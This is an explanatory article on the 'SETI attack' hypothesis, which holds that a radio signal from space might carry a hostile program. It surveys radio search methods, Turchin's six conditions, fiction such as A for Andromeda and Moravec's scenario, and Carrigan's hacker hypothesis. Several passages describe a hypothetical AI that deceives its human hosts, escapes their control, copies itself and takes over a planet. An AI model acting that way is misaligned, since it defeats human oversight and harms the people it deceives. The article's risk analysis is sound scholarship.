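# Passive SETI and the Risk of an Attack by Extraterrestrial AI, from 1961 to 2026

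## Listening for other civilisations, and the attack that is feared

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, is the attempt to find technological civilisations beyond Earth, mostly by looking for artificial radio signals or flashes of laser light. Astronomers have run radio searches since 1960. Nearly all of this work is passive SETI, in which astronomers examine what their telescopes receive and transmit nothing.

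Since 1961 a small number of novelists, physicists and risk researchers have argued that listening carries its own danger, because a signal could contain a computer program that acts against people on Earth once they run it. The risk researcher Alexey Turchin calls this a SETI attack in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, and counts human extinction among its possible results. Nobody has yet received a message from another civilisation, so the arguments on both sides rest on calculations, analogies and a few decoding exercises.

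### What a radio search records

A radio telescope collects radio waves from a patch of sky and turns them into a small voltage. The receiver divides the frequency range into narrow channels, and a computer records the signal strength in each channel over time. Searchers look through the resulting table, which is very large, for a channel whose signal is well above the noise when the signals in neighbouring channels are not.

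SETI researchers look for narrow signals because natural radio signals are mostly wide. Stars, galaxies and quasars spread their radio energy over a broad range of frequencies, whereas broadcasting stations, satellites and radars concentrate theirs in a thin band, as Ehman (2007) explains in *The Big Ear Wow! Signal*. Modern searches use channels only a few hertz wide. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (Zuckerman, 2026) states that no natural process produces a line that thin, so a detection would immediately point to technology. Searches need an enormous number of channels because nobody knows which frequency another civilisation would choose. Covering 3 gigahertz in slices of 3 hertz takes a billion channels. Distance also makes detection harder, because a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the same transmitter were ten times farther away,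 its signal would arrive a hundred times fainter.

The searches are busier than ever, but they have confirmed nothing. Breakthrough Listen, the best-funded of them, had $100 million to spend over ten years, which Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* describes as unprecedented in the field. Its equipment at the MeerKAT array in South Africa copies the telescope's data while other astronomers make their own observations, and splits the data into channels about 1 hertz wide (Czech, MacMahon and Heywood, 2026, *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT*). In June 2026, Mogensen's *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* reported that a search of a comet from another star had found nothing. A search of 33 planetary systems produced one signal that interested its astronomers, but Starr's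 *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (2026) still said that nobody has concrete signs of life elsewhere, let alone technology. The latest project looks at the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun, because observers in that direction could see Earth cross the Sun's face. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) introduced the project in November with pilot results.

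The silence so far is only weak evidence against faint or distant transmitters. Zuckerman estimates that radio searches have covered only a modest share of the few hundred thousand nearby Sun-like stars that matter. The silence is stronger evidence against a neighbour making a serious effort to reach Earth. In Zuckerman's model, the signal from a 60-megawatt transmitter some 650 light-years away, with its beam trained on Earth's orbit, would arrive about ten billion times stronger than the faintest signal modern searches can detect. Even sky surveys that were not looking for alien signals would have noticed it, at least at the frequencies they covered. An attacker wants to be heard, so the silence is also evidence against one close by, but most of the radio band remains unexamined.

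### Why listening gives nothing away

When people hear that contact might be dangerous, the warning is usually about messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which means deliberately transmitting to possible civilisations. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) use the standard diagram of communication to distinguish METI, which encodes and sends a message, from SETI, which is at the receiving end. Humans have sent only a few such transmissions since the first, to Venus, in 1962. Critics object that a transmission reveals Earth's location to unknown recipients, and that the senders have not asked the rest of humanity for permission.

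None of this applies to a telescope that only receives. Earth's radar signals leak into space whether or not anyone on Earth is listening for a reply. The sender of a SETI attack does not need to know that humans exist, because it can broadcast to any planet that might one day have radio astronomers. The harm depends on what those astronomers do with the message.

Turchin nevertheless ranks passive SETI as more dangerous than METI. A hostile message could do harm soon after it arrives, whereas a METI transmission has to travel out before anything can come back. A message can also come from much farther away than an invader plausibly could, so there are more possible senders. (Turchin's remaining reason, that the most malicious messages would also be the most common, depends on messages that copy themselves.) The first two reasons seem right, but they concern how soon and from where harm might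 come, and are little help in judging how likely it is. Listening also has an advantage over transmitting, because people who have received a message can still decide what to do with it, while nobody can recall a transmission.

### A detection without a message

How much a detection would matter depends heavily on whether the signal carries information, as Michael Garrett, the director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, tells Cooper (2026) in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*. A beacon shows only that a transmitter exists. An information-rich signal is modulated, meaning that its strength or frequency varies in a way that lets the receiver recover data, images or code. A radio station that has just come on the air sends an unmodulated signal until someone speaks and the voice modulates it.

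The most famous candidate signal in SETI has no recoverable content. Late on 15 August 1977, Ohio State University's Big Ear telescope picked up a strong, narrow signal near 1420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen gas emits. The telescope's receiver had 50 channels, each 10,000 hertz wide. Every 12 seconds the computer averaged ten readings per channel and printed the result as a single character, using digits for strengths of 1 to 9 times the noise and letters for 10 to 35. A few days later, while reading the printout at home, the astronomer Jerry Ehman found the sequence 6EQUJ5 in channel 2 and wrote "Wow!" beside it.

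The sequence is a list of signal strengths, not a code: about 6 times the noise, then 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5. The strengths rose and fell because Big Ear could not follow a source across the sky, so the Earth's rotation swept its beam past. Any steady point source of radio waves would have produced the same curve over the same 72 seconds. Ehman found that the readings matched the expected curve with a correlation above 0.99.

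It is impossible to tell from the recording whether the Wow! signal also carried a message. The receiver averaged over ten seconds, which would have wiped out any modulation faster than about one cycle every five seconds, including every practical data rate. The six recorded characters, with 36 possible values each, hold at most 31 bits, and the shape of the beam explains almost all of them. Cooper describes the signal as a monotone, but the evidence does not establish this, because the receiver would have printed much the same six characters for a plain tone as for a long message.

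The Wow! signal may not have been artificial. The telescope had two beams that passed over the same spot about three minutes apart, but only one caught the signal, and no later observation has detected it. In *Arecibo Wow! II*, Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues (2025) re-examined photographs of the original printouts and found that earlier analysts had read the channels in the wrong order. They favour a natural source, perhaps a small, cold cloud of hydrogen, over earthly interference, and they matched two weaker signals in the Ohio records to such clouds. According to the project's page at PHL @ UPR Arecibo, updated in September 2026, the new measurements do not solve the mystery.

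Searches still look for a transmitter before they look for a message. SC World's *et could hack internet* reports that Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute has dismissed worries about alien viruses because SETI experiments average their signals and so lose any detailed content. That is reassuring about the first detection but much less so about what would follow, since astronomers who found a beacon would surely look again with equipment able to record rapid changes. Turchin's scenario depends on this second look. In it, a conspicuous beacon draws attention, and a weaker transmitter beside it repeats a long string of ones and zeros. At the 100 bits per second that Turchin suggests, a loop lasting a year would hold about three billion bits, or roughly 400 megabytes.

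### The six conditions

Such a string might contain a program, which is a list of instructions that a machine carries out exactly. Until a machine runs it, a program is only a string of symbols. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Because one universal computer can imitate any other, the sender would not need to know anything about the computers on Earth. The message could describe a very simple machine, which the receivers could imitate in software on their existing computers.

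A seed AI is a small starting program that can learn and improve itself into something far more capable while keeping its original goal. Turchin takes the idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A seed AI would appeal to an attacker because it is small. The sender transmits only the seed, which then grows on the receivers' own machines. Turchin adds that a program short of a full artificial mind might be enough. It would not need to be conscious or creative, provided it could outplay people in the few contests that mattered and contained enough knowledge of computing and electronics.

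For the attack to succeed, all of the following must hold:

1. A hostile sender exists, near enough for its signal to reach Earth.
2. The signal carries enough data to hold the program.
3. The receivers can decode it.
4. Someone runs the program.
5. The program escapes the control of the people running it.
6. Once free, it can do catastrophic harm.

According to Turchin, the sender must be near enough to deliver a lot of data but far enough away that travelling to Earth would be hard, because a civilisation that could easily come here would have little use for a message.

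Since every condition has to hold, their chances multiply, and a strong barrier at any one step lowers the whole risk. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that a hostile sender exists within reach, an 8 in 10 chance that someone runs the program, and a 1 in 2 chance for each of the other four conditions, the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If a strictly enforced ban then makes it a hundred times less likely that anyone runs the program, the whole risk also falls a hundredfold, to 1 in 20,000, although nothing about the aliens has changed.

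Each number must be the chance of that condition given that the earlier ones hold, because the conditions are not independent. For example, a civilisation that wants its program to run on other people's computers will try to make the message easy to decode, so an estimate of the chance of decoding based on an average transmission will be too low.

The product also covers only one route to disaster. Turchin borrows the rule from computer security that one hole is enough to show a system is vulnerable, while showing it is safe means closing every hole. That is a fair reason not to conclude from a low figure for one scenario that the overall risk is low. But it does not make the other scenarios likely, and each needs its own argument.

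### Viruses, Trojan horses and bad news

The six conditions describe a Trojan horse message, which does harm only if the receivers knowingly run or build what it describes. What they build need not be a computer. Turchin imagines a message that offers a new source of energy but gives instructions for compressing ten kilograms of plutonium, which would have consequences for the whole planet. In the TV series *Pluribus*, scientists assemble a virus from a recipe in a radio signal, and it escapes from the laboratory.

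In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory suggested instead that a signal might infect the computers that process it, without anyone choosing to run anything. The sender would not have to persuade anyone, but it would have to write code for machines it had never seen.

Some messages could do harm without a computer. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, give the example of an announcement that the senders will blow up the Sun tomorrow, which could cause panic whether or not it was true. A longer text might weaken a culture gradually. Isolating the computers would not protect against either message, because people could read it on paper. Keeping the text secret might help if a single observatory had received it once, but not if the signal kept repeating and amateurs could pick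 it up.

These distinctions are useful, but they are harder to maintain when someone opens a file. Hippke and Learned point out that a sender might well compress a long message to save transmission time, and the procedure for unpacking it would be code. Even TeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use to print equations, is a complete programming language. Receivers could therefore run the sender's program while believing they were only displaying a document. A rule against running alien code would have to cover the software that unpacks and displays the message.

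## How the idea arose, 1961 to 1988

The fear of a hostile message is almost as old as SETI. In the spring of 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake began Project Ozma, the first radio search, and listened to two nearby Sun-like stars. Fred Hoyle, a British cosmologist who also wrote science fiction, took an interest in the work, and in late June the BBC asked him for a television story about a message from space. John Elliot of the BBC's script department wrote the episodes, and *A for Andromeda* aired in seven weekly parts between 3 October and 14 November 1961. Its audience grew from 7.5 million viewers for the first episode to 12.9 million by the end.

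Writers on SETI risk often cite the novel rather than the serial, and date the novel to 1961. The serial was broadcast that year, but Hoyle and Elliot did not publish the novel until 1962.

Stories about messages from space already existed. In Joseph Schlossel's "A Message from Space", printed in the magazine *Weird Tales* in 1926, an amateur builds a television set and sees an alien, who tells a story like a soap opera, but the amateur can only watch. Hoyle's idea of a message that acts by itself once scientists have built a machine for it seems to have been new. A contributor to a mailing list sketched a signal that would describe the machine needed to run the rest of it. Damien Broderick (2000), an Australian science fiction writer, replied that this was the plot of *A for Andromeda* and that Hoyle was perhaps the first to use it.

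### A computer that arrives by radio

The story is set in Britain in 1970. Shortly before its official opening, a new radio telescope picks up a signal from the Andromeda Nebula, an old name for the Andromeda Galaxy. John Fleming, one of the telescope's designers, realises that the signal is a computer program. The decoded signal contains the design of a more advanced computer, a program for it to run, and data for the program to process.

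The real Andromeda Galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a signal from there would have set out long before our species existed, and its senders could have known nothing about human languages, machines or bodies. Hoyle and Elliot solve this problem by having the computer learn about people after it is built. The government builds it at a military base in Scotland, and its first output is a set of instructions for making living cells. Madeleine Dawnay, a biologist, follows them and produces a primitive one-eyed creature. Fleming then notices that two terminals on the computer affect the brainwaves of anyone standing near them. Christine, who works with Fleming, falls under their influence, grabs both and is electrocuted. The computer then produces instructions for making a human embryo, which grows rapidly into a double of Christine. The team names her Andromeda.

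The terminals are the silliest part of the plot, but the idea behind them is good. Cooper doubts that an alien virus could infect people, because viruses are closely adapted to their hosts. The same objection applies to any finished weapon designed by someone who has never seen the target. It is much weaker against a program that can study the target and design the weapon on the spot.

A foreign power is firing missiles over Britain to show its strength, and Andromeda designs an interceptor that destroys one of them. The government now wants to use her for industry as well as defence. It makes a trade deal with an international conglomerate called Intel (the real company of that name did not yet exist) for her enzyme, which heals damaged cells. Fleming, who has been saying for months that the computer has its own agenda, loses access to it. In Turchin's summary, the humans are at first suspicious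 of the aliens' intentions, but greed for the technology overcomes their suspicion.

This is the most convincing part of the plot, because the officials need only think that the next step is worth its risk, not that the machine is safe, and each step so far has brought some benefit. Fleming can offer them only a warning, while the computer has just shot down a missile. Even Dawnay accepts his view only late in the story. The computer then corrupts the enzyme formula, which makes Dawnay and her assistants ill, and Andromeda finally admits that she is its slave and that it is working to take over humanity.

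Fleming destroys the computer with an axe, and Andromeda burns the copies of the message. The ending depends on there being only one computer and one set of copies, and on the transmission from space having stopped by then, so that nobody can record it again.

Hoyle and Elliot are less persuasive about decoding. The plot depends on Fleming recognising the program and reading the instructions with the help of one institute's computer. The technology did not exist either. In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, Turchin gives two reasons for treating the plot as fiction: most scientists did not believe in strong AI, meaning a program with general abilities like a person's, and nobody could make an organism from its genetic code alone. The biology was so unfamiliar in 1961 that a viewer from Watford wrote to the *Radio Times* to tell other readers that DNA was a real substance. Turchin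 already thought that the second reason was weakening. Biologists have since assembled whole bacterial genomes from synthetic DNA and made them work inside living cells, but they still need an existing cell to do this.

### What sent the message

The BBC followed the serial with *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, in six parts from 28 June to 2 August 1962. The sequel immediately undoes the first serial's ending. Intel, the company to which one of Fleming's colleagues had sold the project's secrets in the first serial, has built a duplicate of the computer in Azaran, a fictional country in the Middle East. Its agent kidnaps Fleming, Dawnay and Andromeda and takes them there. Burning the official copies of a message does little good if somebody has already leaked it, and a rival who suspects that the secret is valuable will try harder to get it.

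The sequel also shows the sender, an intelligence that is, or lives inside, a fixed machine on its own planet, fed by pipes. Its immobility helps explain why it might have sent such a message, since a program that strangers build and run can act in places the sender will never reach. Centauri Dreams' *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (2020) connects this revelation with the views of the astronomer Martin Rees, noting that he is old enough to have watched both serials and that he expects any communication from the stars to come from a machine civilisation.

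The danger in the sequel is partly biological. In the 1964 novel version, Dawnay uses information from the signal to synthesise DNA and creates a malignant bacterium, then saves humanity by making a second bacterium that destroys the first. The computer is also dangerous, but Fleming finds a way to bring it under human control, whereas in the first serial the only safe course was to destroy the alien machine.

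### Four novels and a cat

Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, questioned Hoyle's assumption that scientists would be able to understand a message from space. In Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists have such a message but never find out what it means. Cooper thinks a real case would quite possibly turn out the same way. If so, most of the danger goes away, because nobody can run a program they haven't recognised as one.

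Some danger remains even if the aliens are friendly. The novel briefly mentions the possibility that the message contains instructions for making hazardous substances. People can follow a recipe without knowing what it is for, and they can also misread one. A receiver who builds what a fragment of a longer text seems to describe might cause a disaster that the sender never intended.

Two years later the physicist Richard Carrigan and Nancy Carrigan published *The Siren Stars* as a serial in the magazine *Analog*. The title comes from the *Odyssey*, in which the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can listen without being able to steer towards the music. Richard Carrigan's scientific papers on the danger came more than thirty years later. One of them, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal*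 (2006), suggests that we may have to put wax in the programmers' ears and strap the chief astronomer to the receiving tower.

The joke includes a serious proposal to restrain the listeners rather than the computer. Odysseus arranges his restraints before he hears the song because he knows it will change a listener's mind. Fleming's colleagues made no such arrangement, and once the computer was useful they did not want one. Carrigan also advises finding out the sender's motives before reading too much of the message. This would be difficult with a signal from a distant and unknown civilisation, because the message would be most of the evidence about those motives.

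Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a related remark that the historian George Dyson's Edge essay, *Interstellar Viruses*, also dates to 1970. Most messages can only describe things, as a picture shows a cat, but Minsky pointed out that in computing "you can send the cat itself". A perfect copy of a program is the program, so a sender who transmits all of it needs only a machine at the other end to run it. Hoyle and Elliot had used this fact without stating it. The same fact makes a SETI attack a different kind of threat from, say, a message with the plans for a bomb, where the receivers have to find the materials and build it themselves.

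In James Gunn's *The Listeners* (1972), the signal comes from a planet of the star Capella, and humanity ends up with all the Capellans' accumulated knowledge. The Capellans are dead, but their automatic transmitters have kept broadcasting.

This gives friendly aliens a reason to transmit even if they get nothing back. Automatic equipment could also keep sending a hostile program after its makers had died or changed their minds, and the receiver would have no one to question about it.

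Carl Sagan, the astronomer who did most to make SETI popular, named *The Listeners* as an inspiration for *Contact* (1985). In the novel, a signal again carries instructions for a machine. Nobody knows what the machine does or how it works, and some characters fear that it is a weapon or the work of the devil. People build it anyway, and it carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the aliens and brings them home. Cooper regards the book as a deliberate answer to the paranoia in stories such as Hoyle's.

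According to Turchin, Sagan's characters discuss the risks and decide that aliens who wanted to destroy life on Earth could find simpler ways. This is a fair point about the senders in *Contact*, who can already move people across the galaxy through a wormhole. But for a civilisation thousands of light-years away with radio transmitters and no practical starships, a message may be the simplest way. The characters also assume that an attacker would want to destroy life. Hoyle's computer wanted to rule people, which requires subtler methods than destroying them.

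### Would old civilisations be peaceful?

Richard Carrigan complained that the aliens in science fiction are all bad, whereas scientists assume that they are all good and only want to get in touch. The fiction of Gunn and Sagan is an obvious exception, but many supporters of SETI did treat altruism as likely in any advanced civilisation. Cooper reports a similar argument by Sagan, that a species which has survived long enough to routinely spend large amounts of energy on signals into deep space must be peaceful.

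The argument has two steps. The first is that a listener is more likely to hear a long-lived civilisation than a short-lived one. Suppose that 100 civilisations take up radio, that 99 of them destroy themselves after transmitting for a century, and that one transmits for a million years. The 99 transmit for a total of 9,900 years, compared with a million for the survivor. If someone listening at a random moment hears one of the hundred, there is about a 99 per cent chance that it is the survivor. This step seems right, provided that some civilisations do last that long and keep transmitting.

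The next claim is that the survivors are peaceful, because a warlike species with so much energy would have destroyed itself. This claim is much weaker. At most, it shows that the survivors have stopped fighting each other, and they could still be hostile to outsiders. They could have stopped because they became kind, because one side won, or because they handed control to a single machine with no rivals.

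Turchin replies that "Advanced does not necessarily mean merciful," and adds that even goodwill would not guarantee our safety. Christian missionaries, for example, destroyed traditional religions while trying to help. A much stronger civilisation could do similar damage while believing that it was helping us. Carrigan argues that human ethics may not apply to other species, and that the only standard we can have some confidence in is the survival of the fittest, which is about as far from altruism as one can get. This goes too far, because natural selection has produced a great deal of cooperation on Earth, and it does not imply that every species treats distant strangers as prey.

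Biology gives some reason to doubt that altruists would transmit much. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, consider the two standard explanations for why animals help one another. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. Aliens would not be related to us, and a message between stars might take centuries or millennia to arrive, with no guarantee that anyone would hear it or answer. Cooper concludes that we are less likely to hear from aliens than SETI's supporters hope.

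If friendly civilisations mostly keep quiet and hostile ones have something to gain by transmitting, hostile messages could make up a larger share of the total even if their number stayed the same. A message would then deserve more suspicion than a typical civilisation would. How much more depends on whether an attacker really gains anything, which neither Hoyle nor Sagan had tried to work out in general. Sagan's argument is still a reason not to assume that every old civilisation is a conqueror, but it would be a poor reason for running an unknown program.

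### Moravec's programs that travel

In *A for Andromeda*, one computer tries to take over one planet. According to Turchin, *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) makes a more general claim about programs spreading between the stars. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his book is mostly about how robots might match and then overtake human minds.

In Turchin's paraphrase of Moravec's scenario, people pick up a computer program from space through SETI and download it. The program is an artificial intelligence that promises new opportunities to whoever owns it. It fools its human hosts, makes millions of copies of itself and destroys the hosts. It then uses the captured planet's resources to send "child" copies to many other planets, which are its next prey. Turchin calls this strategy "horrible, but plausible" and compares it to that of a virus or a digger wasp, which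 paralyses another insect and leaves it as living food for its young.

In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec gives his own account of how a mind could travel. He starts with an imaginary operation. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, and lets the patient switch between the real tissue and the imitation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue, leaves the program in its place and moves down to the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the whole mind is running on a computer.

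If this worked, the mind would be a program that could run a thousand times faster or in several copies at once. Moravec writes that it could also "travel over information channels", for instance as a laser message between planets. He imagines an explorer who wants to visit life on a neutron star. The explorer finds a way to build a robot there from local matter, transmits a mind into it, and later beams the mind home with its new memories.

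The traveller in this example arranges for the robot at the destination. The method of travel is much the same in the scenario that Turchin attributes to *Mind Children*, except that the victims provide the machine themselves.

Moravec also estimated how powerful that machine would have to be. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, sends about a million signals to the brain, and each signal changes about ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to compute each change. Imitating the retina would therefore take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, a compromise between those two ratios, to get 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

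That was 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that power in a little over twenty years and personal computers in about forty. The compromise factor is a guess, and changing it could raise or lower the total tenfold, but the trend matters more here. In 1961, Hoyle and Elliot's message had to include the design of an advanced computer, because nothing on Earth could have run the program. If Moravec was right, the receivers would soon have suitable computers of their own, and the sender could leave out the design.

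In *After Life*, Moravec takes a much more optimistic view of meeting other civilisations than the one in Turchin's summary of the book. The article ends with a civilisation of merged minds spreading outward from the Sun and perhaps meeting another that is expanding towards it. Moravec suggests that the two could negotiate a merger, which would require only a way to translate each other's memories.

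The scenario in *Mind Children* adds a new last step, in which the captured planet sends the program on. The sender no longer needs to have any interest in Earth, or even to be alive, because every captured planet becomes another sender. Turchin later used this to argue that hostile messages would come to outnumber harmless ones. The new step also changes what the program must do to succeed. Hoyle's computer had to govern Britain, but a program whose only goal is to be copied can use a planet as raw material for transmitters.

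People kept arriving at parts of this idea independently. Around 2000, Dyson suggested to the physicist Edward Teller that the most successful form of life in the universe would be digital, and would travel as a signal to any civilisation that had invented the computer. Teller advised writing a science fiction book about it. Dyson said that someone probably had, and Teller replied that someone probably had not. The BBC had already broadcast most of the idea to nearly 13 million people.

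### Later changes to the plot

Later fiction has mostly altered what the humans find and what it does to them. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), humans find the hostile AI through archaeology in space, so there is no transmission to intercept and a ban on listening would not help. In the film *Species* (1995), the aliens send a recipe for limitless fuel as bait, along with the DNA for a hybrid creature, which escapes and tries to breed an army. *Pluribus* has neither a computer nor a monster. Its 78-second signal encodes a virus made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, which joins all but 13 people into a single mind instead of killing them. Leaving out the computer makes the message much shorter, but it also removes Hoyle's solution to the problem of distance, which was to have a machine on Earth study the victims. The senders have to design a virus for a species 600 light-years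 away that they have never examined.

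## Could a signal infect a computer unaided?

Richard Carrigan, who had helped write *The Siren Stars* in 1970, raised the danger in the scientific literature three decades later. He spoke about it at a bioastronomy conference in 2002, and his paper "The Ultimate Hacker" appeared in the proceedings in June 2004. He gave another talk at the International Astronautical Congress in Bremen in autumn 2003 and published a second paper, "Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?", in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006. His idea that a signal could infect computers unaided became known as the SETI hacker hypothesis.

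SETI@home made the idea topical. From 1999, volunteers could install a screensaver that downloaded telescope data over the internet and analysed it while their computers were idle. Each download, called a "work unit", was 360 kilobytes. *SETI@home* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 home computers together performed about 10^15 calculations per second. The Fermilab newsletter listed a cluster of computers at Carrigan's own laboratory among the project's top 100 participants.

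In an ordinary search, a signal that damaged computers would damage the observatory's computers first. SETI@home, however, sent its data to volunteers' home computers before any astronomer had looked at the data. Carrigan thought this left the volunteers' computers open to attack, and the press took up the idea. In November 2005, *The Guardian* described Earth's computers as "wide open to a virus attack from Little Green Men".

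Computer security experts were more skeptical. Schneier (2005), in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, called it the most bizarre movie-plot threat to date. In December, Marcus Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, gave a more patient reply. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), Leech made the most generous assumptions possible in the alien's favour and still found that the attack would fail. The day after that announcement, Schneier added a link to "a good rebuttal".

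### Moon rocks and messages

Carrigan based his idea of decontamination on NASA's handling of the first moon rocks, which it isolated in 1969 in case they carried microbes. In an interview with Space.com, reproduced in NBC News Clone's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, he asked for an assessment of the danger and for protective measures before any real signal arrived. He also wanted a workshop with outside experts on computers, languages and signalling. SETI researchers already had a protocol for announcing a detection, but Carrigan thought it was mainly meant to prevent an embarrassing premature announcement.

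He thought astronomers could handle a beacon with a message of less than 100 kilobytes, repeating every ten seconds or so, without too many precautions. A much larger message worried him because its size could hide its purpose. A person examining one byte per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to get through a gigabyte.

Size is a poor guide to whether a message contains a virus, however. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long, so the beacon Carrigan considered harmless would have room for more than 250 copies. The SETI Decrypt Challenge of 2017, a practice message that Hippke and Learned discuss, was about 238 kilobytes, but it was a black-and-white picture that people could print and study on paper. Carrigan's limit makes more sense as a rule about human readers, because a hundred kilobytes of text is a very short book and a team could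 go through every symbol by hand.

The limit might be just large enough for a seed AI. In an early version of the SETI attack argument, Turchin guessed that such a program could be as small as a few hundred kilobytes. Nobody has built one of that size, so the guess is hard to check.

The comparison with moon rocks also has a weakness. Biologists know roughly what kills microbes, so they can heat a sample or treat it with chemicals and leave most of the rock intact. Nobody knows how to remove the harmful part of a program and keep the rest without first understanding what the program does.

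### How much a radio link can carry

None of this matters if a radio signal can't carry a program over such a distance. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon found the limit on the rate at which any noisy channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency band the signal occupies. S is the signal's power at the receiver, and N is the noise power in the same band. The logarithm is the number of times 1 must double to reach the number in brackets.

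If the signal is exactly as strong as the noise, S/N is 1, the bracket is 2 and the logarithm is 1. Each hertz then carries one bit per second, so a band 100,000 hertz wide carries 100,000 bits per second (100 kbit/s). Extra power brings diminishing returns. To carry ten bits per second in each hertz, the signal would have to be 1,023 times as strong as the noise. Doubling the bandwidth less than doubles the capacity, because a wider band also lets in more noise.

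Once the signal is weak, distance sharply reduces the data rate. If the transmitter in this example were ten times farther away, its signal would arrive at a hundredth of the strength. The link would carry about 1.4 kbit/s, and a file that used to take a day would take ten weeks. But the transmitter would still be easy to detect. If it put all its power into a channel 1 hertz wide, the signal there would be a thousand times stronger than the noise. Astronomers could therefore find a transmitter long before they had a telescope good enough to read its message.

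Carrigan assumed a rate of about 100 kbit/s. Leech's *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* treats this as the part of the argument that nobody can reasonably dispute. That rate requires a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a dish at each end as large as the 305-metre one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. Arecibo's dish collapsed in 2020, but an array of smaller dishes with the same total area would also work. Leech also cites a Harvard thesis by Leigh, which used a version of Shannon's formula to show that today's receivers could pick up data from a few dozen light-years away if the transmitter were powerful enough.

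Carrigan's rate applies to a sender who has already picked out the Sun and aimed at it accurately, because the beam from such a dish is only 0.007 degrees wide. Covering the sky would take about a billion such beams. A sender who wanted to reach every planet at once would need far more power or have to accept a much lower rate. Turchin's rate of 100 bits per second is a thousand times slower than Carrigan's.

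The table shows how long it would take to send each item once at each rate. The sizes come from Carrigan's 2006 paper, as reported by Centauri Dreams, except for the AI model's. The model is an illustrative example with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each.

| Content | Size | At 100 kbit/s | At 100 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective content of the human genome | 0.05 GB | 67 minutes | 46 days |
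| Desktop operating system | 1 GB | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| Education through graduate school | 1 to 10 GB | 22 hours to 9 days | 2.5 to 25 years |
| AI model with a trillion parameters | 500 GB | 15 months | 1,270 years |
| A lifetime of images, one a minute | 1,000 GB | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |

At the faster rate of 100,000 bits per second, an ordinary program of one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, would take 80,000 seconds to receive, a little over 22 hours. At the slower rate, astronomers might record a signal for two and a half years to obtain something the size of an operating system, but nobody would record one for 1,270 years. A sender with a slow link would therefore do better to transmit a seed AI.

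Transmission time limits how much even an enthusiastic sender can send. Carrigan imagined an ultimate message from Earth, containing all the world's stored information and a profile of every living person, and estimated its size at 25 exabytes, or 25 billion gigabytes. Sending it at 100 kbit/s would take 63 million years.

These times are minimums, because Shannon's formula gives the maximum data rate, and approaching it takes elaborate error-correcting codes that a stranger would not know how to decode. Garrett (2026) points out in *Beyond the Beacon* that highly compressed data may be practically impossible to tell from noise, whereas an uncompressed message should show some structure. A sender who wanted strangers to read the message would probably use much of the link's capacity for repetition and obvious patterns. The Earth's rotation adds another delay, because sources in most of the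 sky set each day. Recording a 22-hour message would require several observatories around the world, or one observatory and a sender who repeats everything.

### What averaging removes

In 2003, Seth Shostak replied to Carrigan that SETI searches average their signals over seconds or even minutes, and so lose any message. He compared this averaging to a microbe filter.

Where it applies, the filter removes almost all of a message's content. At 100 kbit/s, a receiver that averages over ten seconds replaces a million bits with a single number for the signal's strength. If the message has about as many ones as zeros, the next million bits give almost exactly the same number, so an encyclopedia and a virus would look identical. Shostak conceded that searches for laser flashes were a partial exception, since they could rather easily record a long series of ones and zeros.

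But the objection fails for SETI@home, the radio project that worried Carrigan. It distributed time-domain data (successive readings of the radio signal) to volunteers, so the unfiltered data reached their home computers, which then did the averaging.

Even so, an attacker would have had little control over what was in a volunteer's memory. The readings were a mixture of signal and noise, taken at times the observatory chose. To make them form a particular program, the sender would need a signal strong enough to drown out the noise and would have to guess how the telescope turned it into numbers. The software, moreover, only looked for patterns in those numbers. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with the Berkeley SETI group, said in io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* that the group's searches never execute or decode their input.

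Siemion admitted that the group's own programs did not check this input as rigorously as a security-conscious programmer would check data from the internet. Professionals had thoroughly vetted the security of SETI@home, so the volunteers whom Carrigan worried about may have been better protected than the astronomers.

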